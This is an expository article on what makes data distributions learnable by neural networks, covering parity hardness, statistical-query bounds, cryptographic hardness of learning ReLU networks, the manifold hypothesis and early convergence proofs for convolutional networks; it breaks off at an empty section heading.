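# What Makes a Data Distribution Learnable by Neural Networks: Sufficient and Necessary Conditions

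## What it means for a data distribution to be learnable

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Trained networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and predict text with high accuracy. On some other kinds of data, no practical amount of the same training makes a network do better than guessing. Researchers who study learnable data distributions look for the formal properties of data that separate these two cases.

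### The parts of a learning problem

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components: data, architecture, task and learning rule.

Each example in the data pairs an input with a label. The input is a list of d features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the label is what the network has to predict. The *data distribution* is the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels from which both training and test examples are drawn. It determines how often each input occurs and which label goes with it. If a single rule assigns the correct label to every input, that rule is the *target function*. Many theorems assume a simple input distribution, such as d independent fair coin flips (the uniform distribution on binary inputs), to focus on the target function.

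A network's *architecture* is its formula with the weights left unspecified. A fully connected network with one hidden layer computes R weighted sums of its inputs, passes each through a nonlinear function, and outputs a weighted sum of the results. R is the network's *width*. The usual nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the labels. *Gradient descent* starts from random weights θ and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

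$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where η is the step size. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch instead of all the data. In the one-pass version that theorists favour, each step uses fresh examples, so a bound on steps is also a bound on data. A further variant, noisy gradient descent, uses the average gradient over the whole distribution but adds random noise to every step. Nobody trains real networks on exact averages. The noise is there, as Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, explain, to control how precisely the algorithm can read the gradient.

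*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Theorists usually consider a resource requirement feasible if it grows polynomially in d, like d² or d³, and infeasible if it grows like 2^d.

A *strong* learner reaches any desired accuracy, while a *weak* learner only has to beat the best constant guess by a margin that shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in d. According to *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009), Kearns and Valiant introduced the weaker notion, and Schapire then proved the two equivalent with an algorithm that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. This algorithm reweights the data and calls the weak learner again, so the weak learner must succeed under every input distribution, as the definition in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) requires. On one fixed distribution,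 weak learning can be possible when strong learning is not. Suppose the label equals the first input whenever the second input is +1, and otherwise follows some rule that the network cannot learn. Copying the first input then gives about 75% accuracy, and the network may never improve on that.

### Parity

The standard example of such an unlearnable rule is parity. Each of the d inputs equals +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the inputs in some subset S:

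$$p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

With d = 5 and S = {1, 3, 4}, the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1) has the label (+1)(−1)(+1) = −1. The learner does not know S. It sees uniformly random inputs with their labels and has to label new inputs.

Gaussian elimination solves this problem when the labels are free of noise. Writing +1 as 0 and −1 as 1 turns the product into a sum modulo 2. Each example is then a linear equation in d unknown bits, which record whether each input belongs to S. Slightly more than d random equations almost always determine these bits, and elimination finds them quickly. If a random share of the labels is wrong, elimination fails, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà treat the hardness of this noisy version as a cryptographic assumption.

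A small network can also compute parity. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a construction with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units. The label depends only on the sum of the relevant inputs, which takes just |S| + 1 different values, so the network only needs to compute a piecewise linear function through that many points.

Gradient training can fail to learn a parity on many inputs even when the network is able to express it. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah labelled data by the parity of a random subset of d inputs and trained a ReLU network of width 10d, which is wide enough to express every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 they saw no progress beyond chance in reasonable time. They argue that this happens because the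 gradient is almost the same whichever subset produced the labels.

That explanation concerns a subset picked at random, so one particular parity, such as the product of all d inputs, might still be easy. Shoshani and Shamir addressed fixed subsets for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, trained by noisy gradient descent to maximise the correlation between output and label, which is 1 for a perfect network. They proved that for any fixed subset that is large enough, the correlation stays below exp(−|S|/18) with high probability unless the width, the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|. Because the constants are loose, with 100 hidden units, 10,000 steps, and starting weights and noise of variance 1/d, the theorem applies only to subsets of more than about 1,100 inputs, whereas the 2017 experiment had already stalled at 30. The theorem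 therefore establishes the exponential trend, but the evidence for the sizes at which training starts to fail is experimental.

This failure depends on the network as well as on parity. Shoshani and Shamir point out that any fixed function is trivially learnable by an "algorithm" that returns it, so a hardness claim about a single target has to name the architecture and the training method. Carefully constructed networks trained with SGD can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The choice of starting weights can also help. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that the product of all inputs can be learned with suitable starting weights, but also proves that two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights stay at chance on high-degree parities. The claim that "networks cannot learn parity" is therefore about ordinary architectures with ordinary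 random starting weights, trained from scratch on labelled inputs alone. It does not apply to a large pretrained model, which can write out Gaussian elimination as a program.

### Three separate ways to fail

A network that predicts badly may have failed in any of three respects, and each can fail while the other two are in order.

A network is *expressive* enough for a distribution if some setting of its weights predicts the label accurately. A network with no hidden layer, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, is not expressive enough when the label is x₁x₂, the parity of two ±1 inputs. No choice of weights and constant gives the output the right sign on more than three of the four possible inputs. This is true even though training is easy, because the squared loss has a single minimum, and a few hundred examples are enough to bring the training error close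 to the error on new data.

*Optimisation* concerns whether training finds such a setting in a feasible number of steps. In Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, only optimisation fails. The right weights exist, and training uses averages over the entire distribution, so there can be no gap between the error on old and new examples. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) also reports a failure of optimisation, in a deep network whose weights were set by hand to compute parity exactly, then perturbed with random noise and trained. The network returned to zero error after a little noise but never did after more, even though a perfect solution existed.

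A network *generalises* if its accuracy on the training examples carries over to new ones. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon trained a network on a set of images with parity labels. Optimisation succeeded as measured by the training loss, and the network learned the training set, but it did no better than random guessing on other images.

Training on the same target function thus fails at optimisation when every step uses fresh examples, and at generalisation when the training set is small enough to memorise. A theorem about one of the three aspects therefore cannot replace a theorem about learnability.

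### Why some assumption on the data is unavoidable

By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner needs some assumption about its data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a version of the theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*. For any learning algorithm for two-valued labels, and any number n of training examples below half the number of possible inputs, there is a data distribution that has a perfect target function but on which, with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm's output is wrong on at least 1/8 of new examples. The proof considers 2n equally likely inputs and every possible way of labelling them. The training set leaves at least half of these inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that input. Both produce identical training data, so the algorithm gives the same answer for both and is wrong for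 one of them. Averaged over all labellings, it errs on half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs, and some labelling must be at least as bad as the average. Hirata (2025) gives a computer-checked proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*. With only 30 binary features there are about a billion possible inputs, so the theorem covers training sets of up to half a billion examples.

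Every learner that works from data alone must favour some labellings over others. This preference is called an inductive bias. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the learning rule together.

However, data need very little structure to escape the no-free-lunch theorem. Almost all the labellings in its proof are patternless tables, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) emphasises that such a result requires a strong assumption of structurelessness. With unlimited computing time, a general preference for labellings with short descriptions is enough to learn data that have short descriptions. But parity also has a very short description, since d bits suffice to specify the subset. A preference for simplicity therefore answers the no-free-lunch theorem but does not explain why networks learn photographs and fail on parities.

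### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition on data is *sufficient* for learnability if every distribution that satisfies it is learnable, and *necessary* if every learnable distribution satisfies it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook illustrates the difference with classes of candidate target functions rather than single distributions. Every finite class is learnable from enough examples, so finiteness is sufficient. It is not necessary, because the rules "label 1 if the input is below a", one for each real number a, form an infinite class that can be learned from a modest number of examples. For two-valued labels, a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is both necessary and sufficient. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

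This classical result does not settle what networks can learn, because it covers only how many examples a learner needs and sets no limit on computation. There are 2^d parities on d inputs, so their VC dimension is at most d, and by the classical standard they are easy to learn. The classical result also requires success under every input distribution, while in a theory of why networks work well on photographs, we can assume that the inputs are photographs.

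A sufficient condition for learnability can be true but tell us little about real data. For example, almost any network can learn a distribution in which the label equals the first feature, but no interesting collection of photographs satisfies that condition. Published conditions are far less trivial but have the same kind of problem. A proof may assume that features are independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated. The theorem then doesn't apply to photographs, and if training succeeds on them, it may be for a different reason than the one in the proof. A necessary condition is useful for ruling distributions out, since a network cannot learn data that violate it. But it rules out little if it is so mild that even parity, which is hard to learn by gradient descent, satisfies it.

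Barzilai (2026) observes in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that all earlier proofs that networks gain a computational advantage by learning their own features assumed a specific input distribution. Barzilai's theorem holds for every distribution on its binary inputs, but it restricts the target functions to one constructed family and uses a network whose connections match the known blocks of features in that family. Its running-time bound also grows faster than any polynomial in d.

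In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023) call it a major open problem to characterise the formal properties that make data distributions suitable for deep learning. Several earlier papers had proved sufficient conditions for certain networks, but Alexander and colleagues object that these conditions are "restrictive, and are not argued to be necessary for any aspect of ..." (expressiveness, optimisation or generalisation). Their own condition, based on a measure of dependence between groups of features, is necessary and sufficient, but only for the expressiveness of one type of network.

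The complaint is slightly too strong as a description of the whole literature. A year earlier, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gave a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for learning with SGD. The result covers two-layer networks in a particular large-width limit and target functions that depend on a few of many binary inputs, which are very different from photographs.

The general problem was still open in 2026. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) use parity to argue that no explanation of deep learning can be right if it works equally well for arbitrary targets, so the targets people train networks on in practice must have some property that the worst cases lack. Simon and colleagues list a theory that could capture natural data among the field's ten main open directions.

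## Why conditions on the inputs alone or the target alone are not enough

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that a condition on only the inputs or only the target function is not enough for gradient-based training to succeed. Later authors reached similar conclusions for every efficient algorithm, under cryptographic assumptions. If a condition on one alone were enough, such as smooth or low-dimensional inputs or a target that a small network can compute, nobody would need to check the other.

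### Learning from noisy averages

Many hardness proofs treat gradient descent as a member of a wider class of learners. A *statistical query* (SQ) algorithm never receives individual examples. It submits a function g(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ, and receives a number that satisfies

$$\left|\,\text{answer} - \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)]\,\right| \le \tau.$$

Any number in this range is a valid answer, including the least helpful one. The number of queries measures the cost of learning.

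Gradient descent resembles such an algorithm because every coordinate of its gradient is an average over the data. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, write the query for a single weight θⱼ of a network f as

$$g(x,y) = C\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j}\big(f_\theta(x)-y\big)^2,$$

where the constant C keeps g between −1 and 1. A network with P weights that trains for T steps makes PT queries, and the tolerance stands for the error in each gradient.

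With the squared loss, gradient descent uses less information than the SQ model allows. The derivative of the loss is 2f·∂f − 2y·∂f, and only the second term contains the label, so all information about the target comes from correlations between the label and functions of the input. Theorists call a learner with this restriction a correlational SQ algorithm. In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats noisy gradient descent as one.

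### The gradient for a random parity

Parity on uniformly random bits shows how little such averages can contain. The calculation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues starts from the loss ½(f_θ(x) − h(x))², where h is the target. Let g(x) now be the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, and let G² bound the average of ‖g(x)‖². The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla F_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,g(x)].$$

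The first term is the same for every target, so only the second can help training to find h.

The product of two different parities is again a parity on at least one input, and its average over uniform bits is zero. Different parities are therefore uncorrelated, like perpendicular unit vectors. A single function gⱼ cannot correlate strongly with many perpendicular directions at once. By Bessel's inequality, its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of gⱼ². For a target chosen at random from a set H of uncorrelated functions, this gives

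$$\mathbb{E}_h\big\|\mathbb{E}_x[h\,g]\big\|^2 = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_j\sum_{h\in H}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[h\,g_j]\big)^2 \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_j \mathbb{E}_x[g_j^2] \le \frac{G^2}{|H|}.$$

There are 2^d parities on d bits, so the variance of the gradient over the choice of parity is at most G²/2^d. At d = 100, this bound is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ G². The gradients for two parities typically differ by roughly the square root of this, about 10⁻¹⁵ G, which is far below the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic common in training.

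Sampling noise is an obstacle as well as rounding. At d = 30 the square root is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ G, which a computer can represent easily. But a batch of B examples estimates the gradient with a random error of about G/√B, so the signal exceeds this error only when B is at least about 2³⁰, or a billion. This is consistent with the experiment in which training stalled at around 30 inputs. The architecture affects the bound only through G, so extra depth or width does not remove the problem.

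The bound holds at one fixed setting of the weights. Shamir extends it to a whole training run by assuming that each gradient has an error of up to ε. Let V be the bound on the variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gradient differs from its average over all targets by more than ε for at most a fraction V/ε² of the targets. For every other target, the average is within the allowed error and can be used in place of the gradient. If ε is the cube root of V, the fraction is ε, so over T steps at most a fraction Tε of the targets ever require a different value. Training therefore returns the same network for almost all targets unless T approaches 1/ε, which is about 10¹⁰ steps for parities with d = 100 and G = 1.

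A similar argument covers every SQ algorithm, including those that do not use gradients. Kiani and colleagues adapt a proof that relies on pairs of inputs. When the subset behind a parity is random, the labels of two different inputs are independent coin flips, unless one of the inputs is all +1s. The probability η that two random inputs are identical or that either is all +1s is at most 3/2^d. The average of any query therefore varies little with the subset, and an unhelpful answer rules out at most a fraction 2η/τ² of the parities. Telling a parity from coin-flip labels takes at least τ²/(2η) queries, which is about 2 × 10²³ for d = 100 and a tolerance τ of 0.001.

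These arguments have two gaps. First, the SQ model does not cover gradients on individual examples, which SGD uses. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from such gradients on a list of random inputs. Second, the arguments apply only when the parity's subset is random. Shoshani and Shamir proved their theorem on fixed subsets by using the form of the network instead. The gradient of a ReLU unit contains a step function of a weighted sum, and such functions correlate very weakly with large parities.

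### Smooth inputs with a hard target

The parity result shows that a regular input distribution is not enough, since uniform bits are about as regular as binary inputs can be. But real images and recordings consist of continuous measurements, and smoothness has no meaning for bits. Shamir therefore studied smooth input distributions and found a family of targets that are still hard to learn on them.

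These targets have the form ψ(⟨w\*, x⟩), where ψ is a periodic function with period 1 and values between −1 and 1, and w\* is a hidden vector. The function cos(2π⟨w\*, x⟩), for example, forms stripes perpendicular to w\*, and a longer w\* makes the stripes narrower. If ψ is a zigzag line, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the target exactly on any bounded region, so the obstacle to learning it is not a lack of expressiveness.

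Shamir requires the input density to be a mixture of components whose square roots have Fourier transforms concentrated near zero. This is a form of smoothness, and Gaussians with some spread in every direction satisfy it. The vector w\* has a random direction and length 2r. For Gaussian mixtures, the variance of the gradient over the choice of direction is then at most of order

$$G^2 \exp\!\big(-c\,\min(d, r^2)\big)$$

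for some constant c > 0. As with parity, this holds for any differentiable predictor and at any setting of its weights.

The proof uses the Fourier transform of the cosine, which consists of two spikes, at w\* and −w\*. Weighting the cosine by the square root of the input density blurs each spike into a small bump. If w\* is long and the dimension is high, the bumps for two random directions hardly overlap, so the two targets are almost uncorrelated. The rest follows as for parities, since no fixed function can correlate with more than a tiny fraction of the family. Replacing the cosine with a general periodic ψ only adds bumps at other multiples of w\*.

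This failure comes from a nearly flat loss, not from bad local minima. Shamir considers a learner that fits cos(2π⟨w, x⟩) to such a target on Gaussian inputs. In a two-dimensional example, the loss has a maximum at w = 0, minima at w\* and −w\*, and no other critical points. But it is almost flat except near these points, and in high dimensions a random starting vector almost certainly lands in the flat region. Scaling up the gradient does not help, because its error grows by the same factor.

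The bound is informative only if r is reasonably large, so it concerns targets that oscillate many times across the data. It does not show that slowly varying targets are hard.

### Simple targets with difficult inputs

Shamir's other theorem fixes the target and lets the inputs vary. The target adds up R ReLU units and clips the sum to the interval from 0 to 1:

$$h(W_\star^\top x) = \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{R} \max(0,\langle w_i^\star, x\rangle)\Big]_{[0,1]}.$$

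The weight vectors (the columns of W\*) must be linearly independent and have length at most of order d. The width R must grow with d, but can grow arbitrarily slowly. These conditions are mild and allow random weights.

As with a fixed parity, a theorem about a single target has to restrict the algorithm. Shamir assumes the algorithm is *linearly invariant*, meaning that its predictions stay the same if all inputs are multiplied by an invertible matrix. Ordinary gradient descent has this property only for rotations. It becomes linearly invariant if the data are first whitened, a common preprocessing step that makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Shamir proves that no linearly invariant polynomial-time algorithm can learn the fixed target on every input distribution, assuming that refuting random K-SAT, a problem about random logical formulas, is hard.

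Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all networks of this form on all distributions of binary inputs. Suppose that W is a hard weight matrix and D a hard input distribution. Because the columns of both W and W\* are linearly independent, there is an invertible matrix M with W = MᵀW\*, and so

$$h\big(W_\star^\top (Mx)\big) = h\big(W^\top x\big).$$

The fixed target thus gives the transformed input Mx the same label as the hard target gives x. A linearly invariant algorithm performs equally well on both problems, so M moves the difficulty from the weights to the inputs. If the algorithm learned the fixed target on every distribution, it would also learn the hard target on D, which contradicts the assumption.

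This theorem does not cover gradient descent without whitening. Shamir argues that the theorem is relevant because training often includes whitening or an approximation to it, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network.

### Results for every efficient algorithm

The results on parities and periodic targets cover only methods that use gradients or noisy averages, so other algorithms might still succeed, as Gaussian elimination does on noiseless parities. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) shows that, if a cryptographic assumption holds, small ReLU networks can label some data in ways that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn. This is true even if the algorithm may output any predictor, including a much larger network.

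Daniely and Vardi assume that *local pseudorandom generators* exist. Such a generator turns a secret string of bits into a polynomially longer one. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to the secret bits at ℓ random positions, where ℓ is fixed and the positions are public. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish the output from coin flips. One candidate rule combines the majority of some of the selected bits with the parity of the others. According to Daniely and Vardi, this rule withstands all known attacks.

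The proof turns the generator into a learning problem. Each choice of positions becomes an input, and the corresponding output bit becomes its label. The secret string determines the target function, which a small network can compute because the rule depends on only ℓ bits. An efficient algorithm that could learn this network would predict new labels accurately when they came from the generator, but would be wrong about half the time on coin-flip labels, which can't be predicted from the inputs. Comparing its test error in the two cases would distinguish the generator's output from random bits and so break the generator.

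For a specific input distribution, the encoded positions must also be hidden inside inputs that follow that distribution. With Gaussian inputs, the network needs an extra layer to turn each number back into a bit.

The table lists the hardness results, including later ones from *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023). A depth-2 network has one hidden layer, and a depth-3 network has two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output.

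| Depth of the network that labels the data | Hidden units | Input distribution | Condition on the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any number that grows with d | unrestricted, on binary inputs | polynomial size | Daniely and Vardi |
| 2 | d^ε for any constant ε > 0 | independent biased bits | polynomial size | Daniely and Vardi |
| 3 | d^ε for any constant ε > 0 | uniform bits | polynomial size | Daniely and Vardi |
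| 3 | d^ε for any constant ε > 0 | standard Gaussian | polynomial size | Daniely and Vardi |
| 3 | polynomial in d | standard Gaussian | random noise added, or non-degenerate | Daniely and colleagues |
| 2 | polynomial in d | biased bits plus Gaussian noise | random noise added | Daniely and colleagues |

Daniely and Vardi prove a weaker bound, from a stronger assumption about the candidate rule, for networks with a constant number k of hidden units and unrestricted binary inputs. The running time is at least of order d^(βk) for some constant β > 0. If one published conjecture about the rule holds, β can be 1/21, and learning a network with 210 hidden units takes time at least of order d¹⁰.

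The 2023 results concern whether the hard networks are rare exceptions. In the noisy-weights setting, an adversary chooses the weights, and Gaussian noise then perturbs each one. The learner only has to succeed with high probability over the noise, and is allowed more time if the noise is smaller. The noise makes a weight matrix unlikely to be nearly *degenerate*, meaning that it shrinks some input direction almost to zero.

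These conditions are sufficient at depth 2. Daniely and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that learns such networks in polynomial time from Gaussian inputs if the weight matrix is non-degenerate. At depth 3, Daniely and colleagues prove that learning remains hard. The inputs to the crucial units of their network are at most −1 or at least 2, and the noise shifts them by at most ½. Every unit that should be off therefore stays off, and the perturbed network still encodes the generator. Mild conditions on the inputs and the weights together are therefore not enough either.

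*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer (depth-2) ReLU networks of polynomial size from Gaussian inputs when the labels have a small amount of Gaussian noise. The theorem covers the whole class of networks, including those with degenerate weights, so it does not contradict the algorithm for non-degenerate weights.

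### Random networks are easier

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, who proved the 2023 hardness results, also proved a positive theorem about deeper networks that year. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) covers target networks of any constant depth whose weights are independent Gaussians, scaled as in a standard random initialisation. The hidden layers must be wide enough, and the inputs can follow any distribution on a sphere. For any constant error ε, a polynomial-time algorithm predicts the output of such a network with an average error of at most ε. The algorithm can be SGD on a ReLU network.

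The proof replaces the nonlinear function in each unit with a polynomial. In a random network, the input to each unit is approximately Gaussian, so the polynomial only needs to be accurate on average for Gaussian inputs. The network is then close to a constant-degree polynomial in its inputs, and an earlier theorem shows that SGD on a ReLU network can learn such polynomials.

Three differences explain why this result is compatible with the hardness theorems:

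- *The amount of randomness.* The hard networks have carefully constructed weights and only a little noise. In the positive theorem the weights are entirely random, which destroys any such construction.
- *The accuracy.* An efficient algorithm in the hardness theorems must run in time polynomial in 1/ε, and the depth-3 proof demands an error that shrinks as d grows. The positive theorem fixes ε, and the exponent of its running time increases as ε falls. For a depth-3 ReLU network and ε = 0.1, the bound gives an exponent of order 10²⁶, so it has no practical use as an estimate of training time.
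- *The order of choices.* In the positive theorem, the input distribution is in place before the random draw of the weights. An earlier result by Daniely and Vardi from 2020 shows that random depth-2 networks are hard to learn, even to constant accuracy, if an adversary can choose the inputs after seeing the weights.

The order of choices matters most for a theory of data. The positive theorem allows almost any inputs and typical random weights, but it requires the two to be independent, which is a condition on the pair. Natural data probably do not satisfy this condition, since the rule that separates cats from dogs in photographs depends on what photographs look like.

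### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

The *manifold hypothesis* is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth, much lower-dimensional surface called a manifold. It is probably the best-known condition on inputs alone. Kiani and colleagues studied whether this condition makes the outputs of small ReLU networks learnable, and found that that depends on the manifold's size.

They measure the manifold's smoothness by its *reach*, the largest distance D such that every point closer than D to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A large reach rules out sharp bends and separate stretches of the manifold that pass close to each other. Their negative theorem concerns manifolds in the cube [0, 1]^d whose reach grows no faster than d^α for some α < 1/2. On some of these manifolds, any SQ algorithm that learns one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of width proportional to d needs a number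 of queries exponential in a power of d.

The proof constructs a one-dimensional manifold, a smooth closed curve that passes near exponentially many corners of the cube. The curve follows a Gray code, which orders bit strings so that neighbours differ in one bit. For three bits, one such ordering is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Circular arcs join the successive stretches of the curve. Copying each bit about 4ρ² times widens the arcs and gives a larger reach ρ, but leaves only about d/(4ρ²) independent bits. With d = 100, the curve can pass near 2¹⁰⁰ corners at a reach of 0.5, but only 64 at a reach of 2.

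The curve is smooth and one-dimensional, but its length is exponential in d. At a random point on it, most coordinates are exactly 0 or 1. The proof uses coordinates that rarely change along the curve, and these look almost like uniformly random bits. A small ReLU network can label the points by a parity of these bits, so the SQ bound for parity carries over. In the paper's experiments with a reach of 0.5, overparameterised networks learned random parities on this curve only when d was small, even though every training step used fresh examples.

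The positive theorem restricts this size. Kiani and colleagues call a family of manifolds *efficiently sampleable* if its dimension m is fixed and a polynomial number of random examples is enough for almost every point on the manifold to be close to one of them. Under suitable regularity conditions, this holds if the volume grows polynomially in d. A positive lower bound on Ricci curvature also suffices, because it limits the manifold's diameter. If the reach grows faster than √d, the volume is polynomial as well, so the threshold in the negative theorem is nearly exact. The case where the reach grows at the same rate as √d remains open.

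On such a manifold, interpolation is enough. The learner stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the nearest stored one. If the target network has constant depth and polynomial width and weights, its output cannot change arbitrarily fast. There is a number Λ, polynomial in d, such that

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \Lambda\,\|x-x'\|.$$

To keep the error below ε, the learner needs a stored example within a distance of ε/Λ. Covering a manifold of dimension m and volume V this finely takes roughly

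$$V\left(\frac{\Lambda}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m}$$

examples. This is polynomial in d if V is polynomial and m is constant.

The method needs such dense coverage because it uses only the bound on the target's rate of change. It cannot infer a rule from distant examples, so it needs training data near every point where it has to predict. With m = 10, Λ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10³⁰ examples per unit of volume. The curve through the corners is exponentially long, and the method would need examples all along it.

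The theorem shows that these distributions are learnable, but not that gradient training learns them. The evidence for training comes from an experiment with inputs on a ten-dimensional sphere inside a larger space and targets from a class that is hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. Networks reached a low test error with 1,000 training examples, whatever the dimension of the larger space. Since 1,000 points cover a ten-dimensional sphere very sparsely, these networks must have relied on more structure than the interpolation proof uses.

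## The first learnability proofs for convolutional networks

A condition on the inputs alone or the target alone is not enough, so the early positive theorems restrict both. Alexander and colleagues cite eight papers whose sufficient conditions they consider too restrictive. Two, by Yarotsky (2017) and Wang (2018), bound how closely deep networks can approximate certain functions, so they concern expressiveness, not training. A third, by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), gives a method for learning a convolutional network by tensor decomposition. The other five prove that some training procedure succeeds on data labelled by a convolutional network, or on data built to suit one.

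A *convolutional network* processes its input in small pieces called patches, such as 3 × 3 squares of pixels. The *stride* is the distance between the starts of neighbouring patches, so patches overlap if the stride is smaller than the patch width. The network applies the same set of weights, called a *filter*, to every patch and passes each weighted sum through a nonlinear function. A pooling step then combines nearby results, for example by averaging them. Practical networks have many layers with many filters in each, but most of the early proofs concern networks with one hidden layer and one filter.

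### One filter and Gaussian inputs

Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a network with a single filter w and k patches x[1], …, x[k] that do not overlap:

$$f(x;w)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\,w\cdot x[i]).$$

The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The labels come from a *teacher network*, which has the same form as the trained network but uses a hidden filter w\*, so the trained network can fit the labels perfectly. Brutzkus and Globerson also run gradient descent on the exact average loss, as if data were unlimited, so their theorem is only about optimisation. From a random starting direction, and with a suitable step size, gradient descent reaches a loss of order ε in about 1/ε² steps with high probability.

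The proof needs Gaussian inputs for one calculation. If θ is the angle between two weight vectors u and v, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,u\cdot x)\max(0,v\cdot x)\big]=\frac{\|u\|\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

Because different patches share no inputs, the loss depends only on the lengths of w and w\* and the angle between them, however many weights the filter has. Each gradient step rescales w and adds a non-negative multiple of w\*, so the angle keeps shrinking. With more than one patch, the loss has only two critical points besides w\*, a maximum at zero and a saddle point in the direction opposite to w\*, and a random start almost certainly avoids both.

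Even this tiny network needs some restriction on the inputs. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that, for arbitrary inputs, finding a filter with a small enough error is NP-complete, even though a teacher still supplies the labels. They encode in the inputs the problem of dividing a set of objects into k groups so that no group contains all of any listed subset. In an experiment, they turned a problem with 40 objects and 760 subsets into 800 training examples. A variant of gradient descent got stuck at a loss of 0.06, compared with about 0.1 for a filter of zeros. The same method recovered w\* from 800 Gaussian inputs labelled by the same teacher.

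The proof fails when patches overlap, because the loss then also depends on angles between shifted copies of the filter. For a filter with two weights, a stride of one and a teacher proportional to (−1, 1), gradient descent fails with probability at least 1/4. If gradient descent starts with a positive first weight and a negative second weight, it can never leave that quadrant, and the solution lies in the opposite one.

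In practice this obstacle looks mild. Brutzkus and Globerson tried more than 1,200 teachers with various filter sizes and overlaps, and estimated that a random start succeeded at least one time in 17 for each teacher. At that rate, 50 random starts would all fail about 5% of the time.

### Learning the output weights as well

Averaging keeps the second layer's weights fixed. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, replaced the average with a weighted sum whose weights a₁, …, a_k the network must also learn. They kept the Gaussian inputs, the separate patches, the teacher and the exact average loss. Their algorithm is gradient descent with weight normalisation, which divides the filter by its length so that only its direction matters.

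A bad local minimum now exists. The Gaussian formula shows that the gradient turns the filter towards w\* if the current output weights have a positive inner product with the teacher's, and away from w\* if the product is negative, which leads training towards the bad minimum. Du and colleagues therefore draw one random pair (w, a) and try all four combinations of signs. They prove that at least one of the four reaches the teacher's weights in polynomial time if the output weights start small enough relative to the teacher's. Because the scale of the teacher's output weights is unknown, they suggest halving the starting weights whenever training fails.

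If the teacher's output weights nearly cancel when summed, another of the four combinations ends at the bad minimum with high probability. Du and colleagues measured how often a single random start succeeds, using filters with six weights and 5,000 starts per setting. With 25 patches, the success rate was 50% when the teacher's output weights summed to zero, 73% when the square of their sum was four times the sum of their squares, and 100% when it was nine times as large. With 100 patches, the success rate was only 90% even when it was 25 times as large.

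### Symmetric inputs and overlapping patches

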